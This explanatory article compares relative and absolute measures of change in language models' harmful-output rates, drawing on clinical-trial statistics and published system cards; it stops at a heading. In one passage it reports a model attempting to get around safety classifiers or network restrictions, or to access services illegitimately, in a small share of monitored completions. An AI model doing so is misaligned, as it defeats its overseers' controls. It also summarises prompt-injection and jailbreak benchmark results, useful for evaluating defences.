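# Relative and absolute changes in the rate of harmful AI outputs: how to size, analyse and use the comparison

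## Two ways to state the same change

A harmful-output rate is the share of a model's responses, on a stated set of prompts, that a grader judges harmful. Companies that build large language models measure this rate when they test a new version, and often report it beside the previous version's rate in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Suppose the old model responded harmfully to 2% of the test prompts and the new one to 1%. The company can write that it halved harmful outputs, or that it reduced the rate by one percentage point. Both statements are true, but they give different results when applied to a setting where the old model had a different rate.

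Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from medicine, which has long faced it because a clinical trial also ends in a count of bad outcomes in two groups. In 1958 the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked her colleagues whether to count failures or successes, and whether to compare them relatively or absolutely. These decisions affect what people do with a result. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from 1992 in which physicians' readiness to treat a patient depended on the scale used to report the drug's effect.

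### What goes into the rate

A harmful-output rate depends on the prompt set, the sampled responses and the grader. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a similar measure, the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attempts to elicit undesirable behaviour from a model that a judge counts as successful. Most of their analysis also applies to harmful-output rates.

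The prompts in a test stand in for a wider population of requests, and the test result only estimates the rate in that population. If the prompts are badly chosen, the test measures something other than that rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published collection of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. They judged that only one of the collection's ten prompts on political activities would clearly lead a compliant model to break OpenAI's usage policy. A model can have a high rate on such a set without doing anything its developer forbids.

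A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. The tester therefore has to decide how many replies to draw and how to count them. The harmful-output rate counts single responses. Some studies draw many replies per prompt and record a failure if any of them is harmful, which gives a far larger number. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful reply has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 draws, the number that one such study used. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies per prompt from a version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, at a setting that makes its output very random, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one harmful reply. The study that first published those prompts had reported 31% for the same model from one reply each, though with a different judge.

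Graders, the people or models that label each response, make mistakes. If they make more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's, the rate of harmful outputs can appear to change when it hasn't. A fall from 2% to 1% is therefore evidence about the models only if the tester used the same prompts, counting rule and grading standard for both.

### The table and the measures

Every measure of the change comes from four counts. Suppose the tester gives each model the same 10,000 prompts and records one response per prompt.

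| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| New model | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The old model's rate, 200 in 10,000 or 2%, is the baseline rate. Epidemiologists call such a rate a risk because the outcomes they count are mostly diseases, and the names of the measures use the same word.

The *risk difference*, the absolute measure, is the old rate minus the new rate, here 2% − 1% = 1 percentage point. (Many textbooks subtract in the opposite order, which makes an improvement negative.) The *risk ratio*, the relative measure, is the new rate divided by the old rate, here 1% ÷ 2% = 0.5. A risk ratio of 1 means no change. The *relative reduction* is one minus the risk ratio, here 50%, and is what people usually mean when they say something fell "by half". The risk ratio is undefined when the old model produced no harmful outputs, so that case needs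 separate treatment.

Writers sometimes give the risk ratio as a percentage too, and readers can then mistake it for the relative reduction. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 10*, a guide for health officials, gives the example of a fall in risk from 2.4% to 2%, where the risk ratio is 83% and the relative reduction is 17%. A reader who sees "83%" without a label could think that the risk had fallen by 83%.

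Statistical software often also reports the *odds ratio*. The odds of a harmful response are the number of harmful responses divided by the number of harmless ones, so the old model's odds are 200 to 9,800 and the new model's are 100 to 9,900. Dividing the new odds by the old gives about 0.495, very close to the risk ratio of 0.5. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook by Peng Ding, explains that the two ratios are close because the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p) = p + p² + …, which is approximately p when p is small. The ratios differ more when harm is common. If the rate falls from 20% to 10%, the risk ratio is still 0.5 but the odds ratio is 0.44, and if the rate falls from 80% to 40%, the odds ratio is 0.17. Cochrane, the network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns in its handbook that people who read an odds ratio as a risk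 ratio overestimate the effect, and that published reports quite often contain this error.

### Percent and percentage points

"The harmful-output rate fell by 1%" can mean a relative fall of 1% or a fall of one percentage point. Eurostat's glossary entry *Percentage change* (2021) gives the standard formula for relative change, which is to divide the later number by the earlier one, subtract 1 and multiply by 100. By that formula, a 1% fall from a baseline of 2% leads to 1.98%, or 198 harmful responses in 10,000. A fall of one percentage point leads to 1%, or 100 harmful responses in 10,000. The percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages, so a risk difference should always be stated in percentage points, and "percent" kept for the relative reduction.

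### How the baseline connects them

One line of algebra links the absolute and relative measures. A glossary from the University of Nottingham defines the relative reduction as the old rate minus the new rate, divided by the old rate. The top of that fraction is the risk difference. Multiplying both sides by the old rate gives

**risk difference = baseline rate × relative reduction**

In the example, a 50% relative reduction from a baseline rate of 2% is an absolute reduction of 1 percentage point (2% × 50%). Any two of these quantities are enough to calculate the third, but the relative reduction alone is not enough to calculate how many harmful outputs the change removed.

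The same relative reduction can give very different risk differences, depending on the baseline. Colnet and colleagues take figures from trials of drugs that lower blood pressure, where the bad outcome is a stroke within five years. Treatment multiplied the risk by 0.6, a relative reduction of 40%, both in patients with a moderate baseline risk (about 20%) and in those with a mild one (about 1.5%). By the identity, the risk difference is 8 percentage points for the moderate-risk patients (20% × 40%) and 0.6 of a point for the mild-risk patients (1.5% × 40%).

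The same arithmetic applied to a language model, at three baselines, gives the following.

| Baseline rate | New rate if halved | Risk difference if halved | New rate after a one-point fall | Relative reduction from a one-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 19% | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 1% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 point | impossible | none |

"Halved" and "down one point" describe the same change only in the middle row, where the baseline is 2%. At a 20% baseline, halving the rate removes ten times as much as cutting it by one point. At 0.2%, a one-point cut is impossible because the rate would have to fall to −0.8%. Cochrane gives a medical example: if a trial finds a reduction of 10 percentage points and someone applies it to patients whose risk is only 7%, the predicted risk is −3%. A relative reduction never produces a negative rate, but it sounds equally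 impressive however few outputs it represents. Cochrane's example is a risk ratio of 0.75, which could describe a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%.

### Counting harmful or harmless responses

Developers often report the share of responses that were harmless, under a name such as "safe response rate". In the example, that share rises from 98% to 99%. The risk difference is still one percentage point, with its sign reversed, but the ratio is now 99 ÷ 98, or about 1.01, a relative rise of 1%. The same result can therefore be reported as "harmful outputs fell by 50%" or "harmless outputs rose by 1%", and both are correct relative statements. The gap between the two relative figures grows as models improve. A harmless rate that goes from 99.8% to 99.9% also means half as many failures, although both rates round to 100%.

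The odds ratio does not have this problem, because swapping the labels only inverts it (0.495 becomes 2.02). For the risk ratio, the analyst has to choose which outcome to count, and Cochrane advises choosing before looking at the data. Its rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome, which in most safety tests is the harmful response.

Sheps had a deeper reason for the same choice, which Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* using the polio vaccine. If the vaccine gives nobody polio, the relative reduction in polio is the proportion protected among people who would have caught it without the vaccine. The relative rise in people *without* polio does not correspond to any such group. For harmful exposures such as smoking, Sheps reversed the choice and measured the loss among people who would otherwise have survived.

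For the two models, a relative reduction of 50% means that the new version fixed half of the old version's failures, assuming it introduced no new ones. That assumption is less safe for a language model than for a vaccine, because further training can easily cause failures on prompts the model used to handle well. A new version that fixed 130 of the 200 failures and added 30 others would also end with 100, and the table above would be the same. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two versions prompt by prompt, and even then the randomness of individual responses makes the distinction less clear.

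### Confidence interval, significance level and power

The observed rates are estimates, and a second test with fresh prompts would give somewhat different counts. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range for the true change, built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests if its assumptions hold. For the table above, the usual approximation treats all responses as independent and gives intervals of about 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points for the risk difference and 0.39 to 0.63 for the risk ratio. With a tenth of the data (20 harmful responses in 1,000 against 10 in 1,000), the estimates stay the same but the intervals widen to between −0.1 and 2.1 points and between 0.24 and 1.06. Halving is still the best single guess, but the data are also compatible with no change. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and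 power*, stress that the 95% describes the method over many uses, and that any one interval either contains the true value or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies of how people interpret statistics, found that a high proportion of people overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value.

The *significance level* is a cut-off, usually 0.05, that the tester fixes before seeing any data. The tester then computes a P value, which is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if there were no real change and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. If the P value is at or below the cut-off, the result counts as statistically significant. "No change" is the same hypothesis on every scale, because a risk difference of 0, a risk ratio of 1 and an odds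 ratio of 1 are equivalent, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes. If one model gives 20 harmful responses in 1,000 and another gives 10 in 1,000, the P value is about 0.07, so the halving is not significant at 0.05. Greenland and colleagues call it a mistake to conclude from such a result that there was no effect. It is also a mistake to assume that a significant change is large. With a million responses from each model, a fall from 2% to 1.9% would be highly significant but would be a relative reduction of only 5%.

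*Power* is the probability, calculated before the test, that the test will detect a change of a stated size if that change is real. If the true rates are 2% and 1%, a test with 1,000 responses from each model has a power of a little under one half at the 0.05 level, so it would miss the halving more often than not. Investigators commonly aim for 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even with 80% power, two studies of a real effect will both reach significance only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one will, which readers may mistake for a contradiction. Power also depends on the size of the change. At a 20% baseline, a test with ample power to detect a halving may have very little power to detect a fall of one percentage point, so the number of prompts has to be based on the claim the developer wants to make.

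## What the change means once the model is in use

### From a rate to a count

A test gives a rate, but the harm a model does in use depends on how many harmful outputs it produces. To estimate that number, a developer also needs to know how many messages people send and what share of them are risky, meaning that the model could plausibly give a harmful response (a failure, for short). The expected number of harmful outputs is

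**messages × share that are risky × failure rate on risky messages**

Suppose people send a model one billion messages a week and 0.01% of them, or 100,000, are risky. If the old model fails on 20% of the risky messages and the new model on 10%, the expected number of harmful outputs falls from 20,000 a week to 10,000. This figure counts all harmful outputs equally, however severe they are. The developer can express the fall per risky message or per message of any kind.

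| Denominator | Old rate | New rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 risky messages | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| 1 billion messages | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.001 point | 0.5 |

Both rows describe the same 10,000 prevented outputs, yet one risk difference is ten thousand times the other. A risk difference therefore means little without its denominator. The ratio is the same in both rows because changing the denominator divides the old and new rates by the same number.

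This works only if both rows count the same failures. Suppose both models also fail on 0.001% of ordinary messages, which adds about 10,000 harmful outputs a week. The total then falls from 30,000 to 20,000, a reduction of a third. The update still prevents 10,000 harmful outputs a week, but it halves only those from risky messages.

Counting people instead of messages also changes the ratio. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, but 0.07% of the users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each of these users sends ten risky messages and failures are independent, 89% of them receive at least one harmful response from the old model in the example and 65% from the new one. That is a relative reduction of 27%, although the rate per message has halved.

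The accuracy of the count depends on the accuracy of the estimated risky share. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can noticeably change the reported numbers. Because of rounding alone, a share reported as 0.01% could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%. In the example, the number of prevented outputs could then be anywhere from 5,000 to 15,000 a week, while the ratio would stay at 0.5. The count of harmful outputs also depends on how much the model is used. If the number of messages doubles while the failure rate halves, the model produces as many harmful outputs as before.

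### From a hard test to ordinary traffic

The calculation requires failure rates on the risky messages people actually send, but developers often measure them on deliberately hard prompts. OpenAI chooses test cases that are likely to produce bad responses, so that scores stay well below perfect, leaving room to measure progress. It cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. The baseline failure rate in real traffic is probably much lower, and the developer has to decide whether the ratio or the difference measured in the test still applies there.

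A large absolute reduction measured in testing usually can't occur in real traffic, because it exceeds the whole baseline rate there. Applying the ratio to that baseline at least gives a possible rate, but that rate is correct only under certain conditions.

Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, worked out these conditions for drug trials. Their argument needs two quantities, which for language models would be the following. The *remaining share* is the proportion of the old model's failures on which the new model still fails. The *new-failure share* is the proportion of the old model's harmless responses that become harmful with the new model. In any setting,

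**new rate = baseline rate × remaining share + (1 − baseline rate) × new-failure share**

If the update causes no new failures, the second term is zero and the risk ratio equals the remaining share. The ratio from the test then holds in traffic at any baseline, provided the remaining share is the same there. If the update does cause new failures, the second term matters more as the baseline falls, because there are more harmless responses that could become harmful and fewer old failures to fix. Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that, in this case, the true new rate in a setting with a lower baseline is higher than the rate calculated from the test ratio.

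The error can be large. The table below uses a remaining share of 5% and a new-failure share of 1%, the values in one of their examples, and adds a hard test with a baseline of 70%.

| Setting | Baseline rate | New rate | Risk ratio | New rate predicted from the hard test's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 70% | 3.8% | 0.05 | 3.8% |
| Traffic with a moderate baseline | 5% | 1.2% | 0.24 | 0.27% |
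| Traffic with a low baseline | 0.5% | 1.02% | 2.04 | 0.03% |

The update removes 95% of failures on the hard test but doubles them in the low-baseline traffic. Huitfeldt and colleagues therefore advise against applying a ratio from one setting to another unless the remaining failures far outnumber the new ones in both. A test built from the old model's failures is poorly suited to checking this because it contains few prompts that the old model handled well. The developer also needs to run both versions on ordinary prompts and look for responses that got worse.

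Even without new failures, the share of failures that remains may differ between the test and traffic because the mix of failures differs. Colnet and colleagues show that an overall risk ratio is an average of the subgroup ratios, weighted by each subgroup's share of the baseline failures. Suppose the update has a risk ratio of 0.2 in short conversations and 0.8 in long ones. If short conversations account for 90% of the old model's failures on the test, the overall ratio is 0.26. If they account for only 30% of its failures in traffic, the ratio there is 0.62. The developer would report a 74% reduction in failures, but users would experience a 38% reduction. A developer who has measured the ratio for each kind of conversation can recalculate the average with the weights from traffic, as long as the test includes every kind that occurs there.

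The risk difference has a similar formula, but its weights are the subgroups' shares of requests, which do not depend on the old model's failure rates. For this reason, Colnet and colleagues consider it easier to generalise in many settings. The developer needs to know only which features of a request change the size of the improvement in points, and can ignore features that change only the baseline. This advantage mostly disappears for harmful outputs, because an update can only remove failures that exist, so the improvement in points usually depends on the baseline.

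The difference can still be nearly constant when one cause of failure affects all requests equally. Colnet and colleagues describe a trial in which some participants have to play Russian roulette. The game kills one player in six, but it changes the outcome only for people who would otherwise have survived the trial period, so it raises the death rate by one sixth of their share. Fixing a software fault that makes 1% of all replies harmful at random works the same way. In traffic with few other failures, the fix lowers the rate of harmful replies by almost exactly one percentage point. On a hard test where the model fails on 60% of prompts for other reasons, it lowers the rate by only 0.4 of a point. The difference would be similar in two settings with low baselines, but the result from the hard test would not apply to traffic.

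If an update fixes some kinds of failure and causes others, the relative and absolute changes measured in a test may both fail to predict the change in use. If the mix of requests also differs between the test and real traffic, the developer has to measure each kind of failure separately or grade a sample of traffic.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published both test results and traffic estimates for an update to ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, so the two can be compared. The update, released on 3 October, changed how the model responds to people in distress. The figures below come from the announcement and from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives some of the test scores more precisely. The table shows failure rates, converted from the compliance rates OpenAI published for the automated tests.

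| Area | Share of messages | Relative reduction in traffic | Relative reduction in clinicians' ratings | Failure rate on the automated test | Relative reduction on that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 72.7% → 7.4% | 90% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 23% → 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 49.3% → 2.4% | 95% |

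These reductions do not all have the same baseline. OpenAI compared the new version with the GPT-5 version of 15 August for traffic and the automated tests, but the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI credits the 65% reduction measured in suicide and self-harm traffic to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so the figure does not measure the model's effect alone. The automated compliance scores for this area, 77% and 91%, do not match any row of the addendum, whose two self-harm rows show failures falling by 47% and 44%.

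The results for psychosis and mania include two figures of 65 that measure different things. In traffic, failures fell by 65%. On the automated test, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, which is a gain of 65 percentage points but a relative reduction in failures of 89% (90% with the addendum's unrounded scores). Neither figure is evidence for the other. For failures in traffic to have also fallen by 65 percentage points, the old model would have had to fail in nearly every such conversation, because 65 points divided by a 65% reduction gives a baseline of about 100%.

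The test's ratio did not carry over well to traffic either. For psychosis and mania, 10% of failures remained on the test and 35% in traffic, more than three times as many as one would expect from the test. For emotional reliance, the figures were 5% and about 20%. They were close only for suicide and self-harm, at 39% and 35%. Huitfeldt and colleagues predict gaps in the direction of the two large ones when an update causes some new failures and the baseline is lower in traffic than on the test, but these gaps are weak evidence for that explanation. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had not handled ideally, which favours the new version. It also graded the addendum's tests by whether an output broke its policies, whereas the traffic estimates count every response that does not fully comply with the desired behaviour.

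Neither document gives the failure rate in traffic before or after the update, so readers can't work out how many bad responses it prevented. In the earlier example of 100,000 risky messages, if the old version failed on 20% of them, a 65% reduction prevents 13,000 failures a week and leaves 7,000. If it failed on 1%, the same reduction prevents 650 and leaves 350. Both calculations assume that OpenAI measured the reduction on messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI describes what it measured more broadly, as challenging conversations related to mental health.

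OpenAI also does not report what share of either model's responses the clinicians judged undesirable, so the risk differences are unknown. It does give sample sizes for the three areas (677, 630 and 507), which add up to roughly the 1,800 model responses it says the clinicians reviewed.

One row of the addendum shows that the share of acceptable responses to prompts about extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, so failures rose from 6.7% to 7.5%. The change may be due to chance, but it shows how much the choice of ratio can matter when results get worse. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that when an update only adds failures, the ratio of harmless rates is the one to carry over. Suppose the old model failed on 0.1% of such requests in traffic. The ratio of failure rates (1.12) gives a new failure rate of 0.11%, and the ratio of harmless rates (0.991) gives 0.96%. A developer who used the ratio of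 failure rates could underestimate the added failures by a factor of more than fifty.

Later figures from the company are harder to interpret because it gives neither the starting rates nor any rate in traffic. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that "safe-response performance" improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. On tests spanning several conversations, with the newer GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39% for suicide or self-harm and 52% for harm to others. These results also come from deliberately difficult internal tests.

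If the 50% is a relative rise in the rate of safe responses, the rate could have gone from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters of the failures, or from 20% to 30%, which removes one eighth. With a relative rise, the old rate can't have been above 67%, because the new one would then exceed 100%. If the 50% means percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%.

Anthropic has published an absolute rate from use, though for a different behaviour and only for use inside the company. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which is fewer than 100 per million. Anthropic calls this rate comparable to that of another of its models, Mythos 5, but readers cannot calculate a ratio or a difference from an upper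 limit for one model and the word "comparable" for the other.

### Repeated attempts

All these rates describe a single response or conversation, but a person who wants a harmful output can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

When *p* × *k* is small, the probability of success is close to *p* × *k*, so halving *p* nearly halves it. When *p* × *k* is large, the probability is already close to 100%, and halving *p* hardly changes it.

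Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 can be compared with this formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan for attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Gray Swan measured the attacks' success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the numerical results.

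| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Independent attempts at the reported rate | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Independent attempts at half that rate | 2.35% | 21.2% | 90.7% |

If attempts were independent, halving the one-attempt rate would cut an attacker's chance of success by 45% over ten attempts but only 9% over a hundred. It would still double the average number of attempts needed to succeed, from about 21 to about 43. This helps an operator who can detect and block attackers early, but does much less against someone with unlimited tries.

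The reported success after 100 attempts is far below what independence predicts. A likely reason is that the model is more vulnerable in some situations than in others. An attacker who has failed fifty times is probably in a situation where the model resists well, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average first attempt. A simple mixture, in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of situations and no chance in the rest, reproduces the three reported figures almost exactly. Other mixtures would fit them too, but this one shows that an update can halve the one-attempt rate in ways that have very different consequences for a persistent attacker.

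| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture before the update | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% |
| Update halves the chance per attempt in vulnerable situations | 2.4% | 20.0% | 61.6% |
| Update makes half of the vulnerable situations safe | 2.4% | 17.1% | 31.5% |

If the update makes every vulnerable situation somewhat harder to exploit, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds almost as often as before. If it makes half of those situations completely safe, the attacker succeeds half as often. A test with one attempt per situation can't distinguish the two cases because it gives the same average rate in both.

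Other results in the same system card resemble each of these cases. In these tests, the attacking system adapted its attempts over time, which is another reason not to assume that attempts are independent. Anthropic tested safeguards for computer-use tasks on two models, both without extended reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.5, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 0.71% to 0.32% on one attempt and from 28.6% to 14.3% within 200 attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they reduced the one-attempt rate from 28.4% to 18.9%, but the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The 200-attempt rates are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 situations. If so, the outcome changed in a net of one situation for Sonnet 4.5 and two for Opus 4.5, and either change could be chance.

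Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also did much worse against persistent attackers. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. One overall rate for the model would hide this difference between settings.

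By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark it used for Opus 4.5, because its models scored at or near the best possible result. On the replacement benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.2% with Claude Opus 5 on one attempt, and from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts. The relative reductions are similar, at 60% and 64%, as expected while *p* × *k* is still small. The risk differences are 0.3 and 3.5 percentage points, so the absolute improvement looks more than ten times larger per attacker than per attempt. The results do not cover 100 or 200 attempts, where the earlier models did much worse.

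Without further information, these percentages can't be used as the failure rate when calculating expected harmful outputs. Anthropic selected the 1,130 attacks in the new benchmark because they worked well against several models, so they are stronger than a typical attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Average attack success rates in tests with hidden instructions ranged from 2.94% to 3.77%, but these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments. The probability of a breach in real use also depends on how many people attack the model, how good their attacks are and how long they persist.

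## Choosing the measure that fits the decision

When a developer compares two versions of a model, the figure it needs from the test depends on the decision it is making. To judge whether the new model is safe enough to release, it needs that model's own rate of harmful outputs. To judge whether a safeguard justifies the harmless requests it blocks, it needs the number of harmful outputs prevented. To show that a cheaper or faster version is no worse, it needs a limit on the acceptable increase. To learn whether a training method works on many models, it usually needs the ratio of the two versions' rates.

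### A ceiling on the rate

When a developer has set a maximum acceptable rate of harmful outputs, the old model's rate is irrelevant. If the maximum is 5%, a model whose rate has halved from 20% to 10% is still above it, while one whose rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% is well below it. The developer needs the new model's rate and an upper confidence bound on it, because the observed rate on one test can be lower than the true rate. If a model fails on 8 of 200 prompts, the observed rate is 4%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 7%, so the developer can't yet conclude that the true rate is below 5%. With 4 failures in 200, the bound is about 4.5%, so the developer can conclude this at the 95% confidence level.

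xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, published a risk management framework in August 2025 with a ceiling of this kind. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the blog AI Lab Watch, the company's condition was that a model with dangerous capabilities should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The scale is absolute, but the post points out that xAI did not specify whether the figure includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A ceiling on single responses also does little to stop someone who can keep trying. xAI (2026) has since issued a newer framework, dated 30 June 2026, so readers should treat the 1 in 20 as a 2025 rule.

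Numerical ceilings are unusual in company policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most other developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" often lack measurable conditions.

MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, also uses an absolute threshold. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reserves the top grade for systems that give harmful responses to at most 0.1% of prompts. The grade is not a release rule, but Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the grades in *AILUMINATE*, intended them to help non-specialists answer questions such as "Should I release this system?"

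### The cost of a safeguard

Most safeguards block some harmless requests, so the developer has to compare the number of harmful outputs prevented with the number of harmless requests blocked. A ratio of harmful-output rates gives neither number. Suppose a filter halves the harmful-output rate and wrongly refuses 0.5% of all requests. The table shows its effect on a million requests in two products.

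| | Product with a 2% baseline | Product with a 0.002% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful outputs averted | 10,000 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refusals per harmful output averted | 0.5 | 500 |

The filter is an easy choice for the first product. For the second, the choice depends on how severe the harm is. Few developers would refuse 500 harmless requests to prevent one rude reply, but many would to prevent one set of usable instructions for a nerve agent.

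The counts also help the developer decide where to put the filter. If 90% of the second product's harmful outputs come from an identifiable 10% of its traffic, a filter on that traffic alone averts nine harmful outputs per million requests instead of ten, and refuses about 500 harmless requests instead of 5,000, or 56 for each harmful output averted. The narrower filter looks worse by the ratio, because it reduces the product's overall rate by 45% instead of 50%.

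### Rare and severe harms

Some people prefer ratios for severe, rare harms because differences in percentage points make these harms look trivial. Suppose the rate of a very dangerous type of output rises from one in a million to two in a million. The risk difference is 0.0001 of a percentage point, which most reports would round to zero, while the ratio shows a doubling. Over a billion uses, the increase adds 1,000 such outputs.

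The example is a good argument against percentage points but a weaker one for ratios, because the 1,000 events are themselves an absolute measure (the risk difference multiplied by the number of uses). A rise from one in a billion to two in a billion is also a doubling, but it adds only one event per billion uses. For harms this rare, the developer should state the change in events per million or per billion uses. The ratio is still worth giving too, because a doubling suggests that something in the model or its safeguards has changed. Detecting the doubling in the example would take more than 20 million responses from each model, so the evidence would have to come from monitoring the model in use rather than from an ordinary test.

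Severe harms can also disappear inside an average. Suppose a test has equal numbers of prompts in two categories.

| Category | Old rate | New rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Severe | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Equal-weight average of the rates | 2.55% | 1.1% | 0.43 |

The pooled rate falls by 57% even though severe failures have doubled. Switching to a relative measure does not resolve this, because the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating the ratios. The average of the two risk ratios is 1.2, which would suggest a 20% rise. Both averages use weights that come from the number of categories and prompts in the test, which is unrelated to how much harm a failure does.

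The developer could weight each failure by its severity. If a severe failure counts as much as 100 mild ones, the weighted total rises by 47%, from 15 to 22 per hundred prompts in each category. If it counts as much as 10, the total falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The choice of weight is a value judgement that readers may not share, so it helps to give the break-even point as well. The update prevents 30 mild failures for each severe one it adds, so it is an improvement only for someone who considers a severe failure less than 30 times as bad as a mild one. Reporting the categories separately lets readers make this calculation themselves.

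### Showing that a new version is no worse

A developer replacing a model with a cheaper or more capable one may need to show only that the new model is not much more harmful. Failing to find a significant difference does not show this, so the developer needs a non-inferiority test. The developer sets a margin, the largest increase in the rate of harmful outputs it would still accept as "no worse", and the new model passes only if the entire confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin.

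The margin can be a difference or a ratio, and the choice can decide the result. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, show this with a trial of oral against intravenous antibiotics for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on the standard intravenous drugs. They would accept any failure rate below 10% on oral drugs, because these let patients leave hospital sooner. White and colleagues then suppose that treatment fails in 20 of 400 patients on intravenous drugs and 24 of 400 on oral drugs.

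| Margin | Observed increase (95% interval) | P value (cut-off 0.025) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1.0 point (−2.2 to 4.2) | 0.007 | No worse |
| Doubling | 1.20 times (0.67 to 2.14) | 0.041 | Not shown |

A margin of five percentage points and a margin of a doubling both describe a rise from 5% to 10%, but they agree only if the true rate on the standard treatment is exactly 5%. The data are also compatible with a true rise from 3% to 7%, which is within five points but more than a doubling. Data from the same patients can therefore rule out one margin and not the other.

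The stricter margin needs a larger trial. For 90% power, White and colleagues calculate 400 patients per arm for the five-point margin and 832 for the doubling. The usual approximations, which Li, Quartagno and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, also use, show where the gap comes from. If both true rates are *p*, the number needed in each group is

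**difference margin *d*: n = 2z² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²**

**ratio margin *m*: n = 2z² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × (ln m)²)**

where *z* is 3.24 for 90% power and 2.80 for 80%, with a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. When the two margins allow the same new rate, the ratio version needs ((m − 1) ÷ ln m)² times as many observations, which is 2.08 for a doubling.

Suppose two versions of a language model both have a true harmful-output rate of 1%, and the developer wants 80% power. A margin of 0.5 percentage points needs about 6,200 prompts per version, while a ratio margin of 1.5 needs about 9,500, although both allow a rise to 1.5%. Stating the ratio margin in terms of harmless responses (a fall from 99% to 98.5%, or a ratio of 0.995) lowers the requirement to about 6,200, so a developer could make the test easier by changing which outcome is counted.

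Li and colleagues found the same effect in a trial of fertility treatments. The trial would have needed 133 couples per arm if it compared the treatments by the ratio of success rates, 190 by the difference in rates, and 235 by the ratio of failure rates. One of its comparisons passed on the ratio of success rates but failed on the ratio of failure rates. Li and colleagues advise choosing the scale in advance, as do White and colleagues.

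### Which scale for the margin

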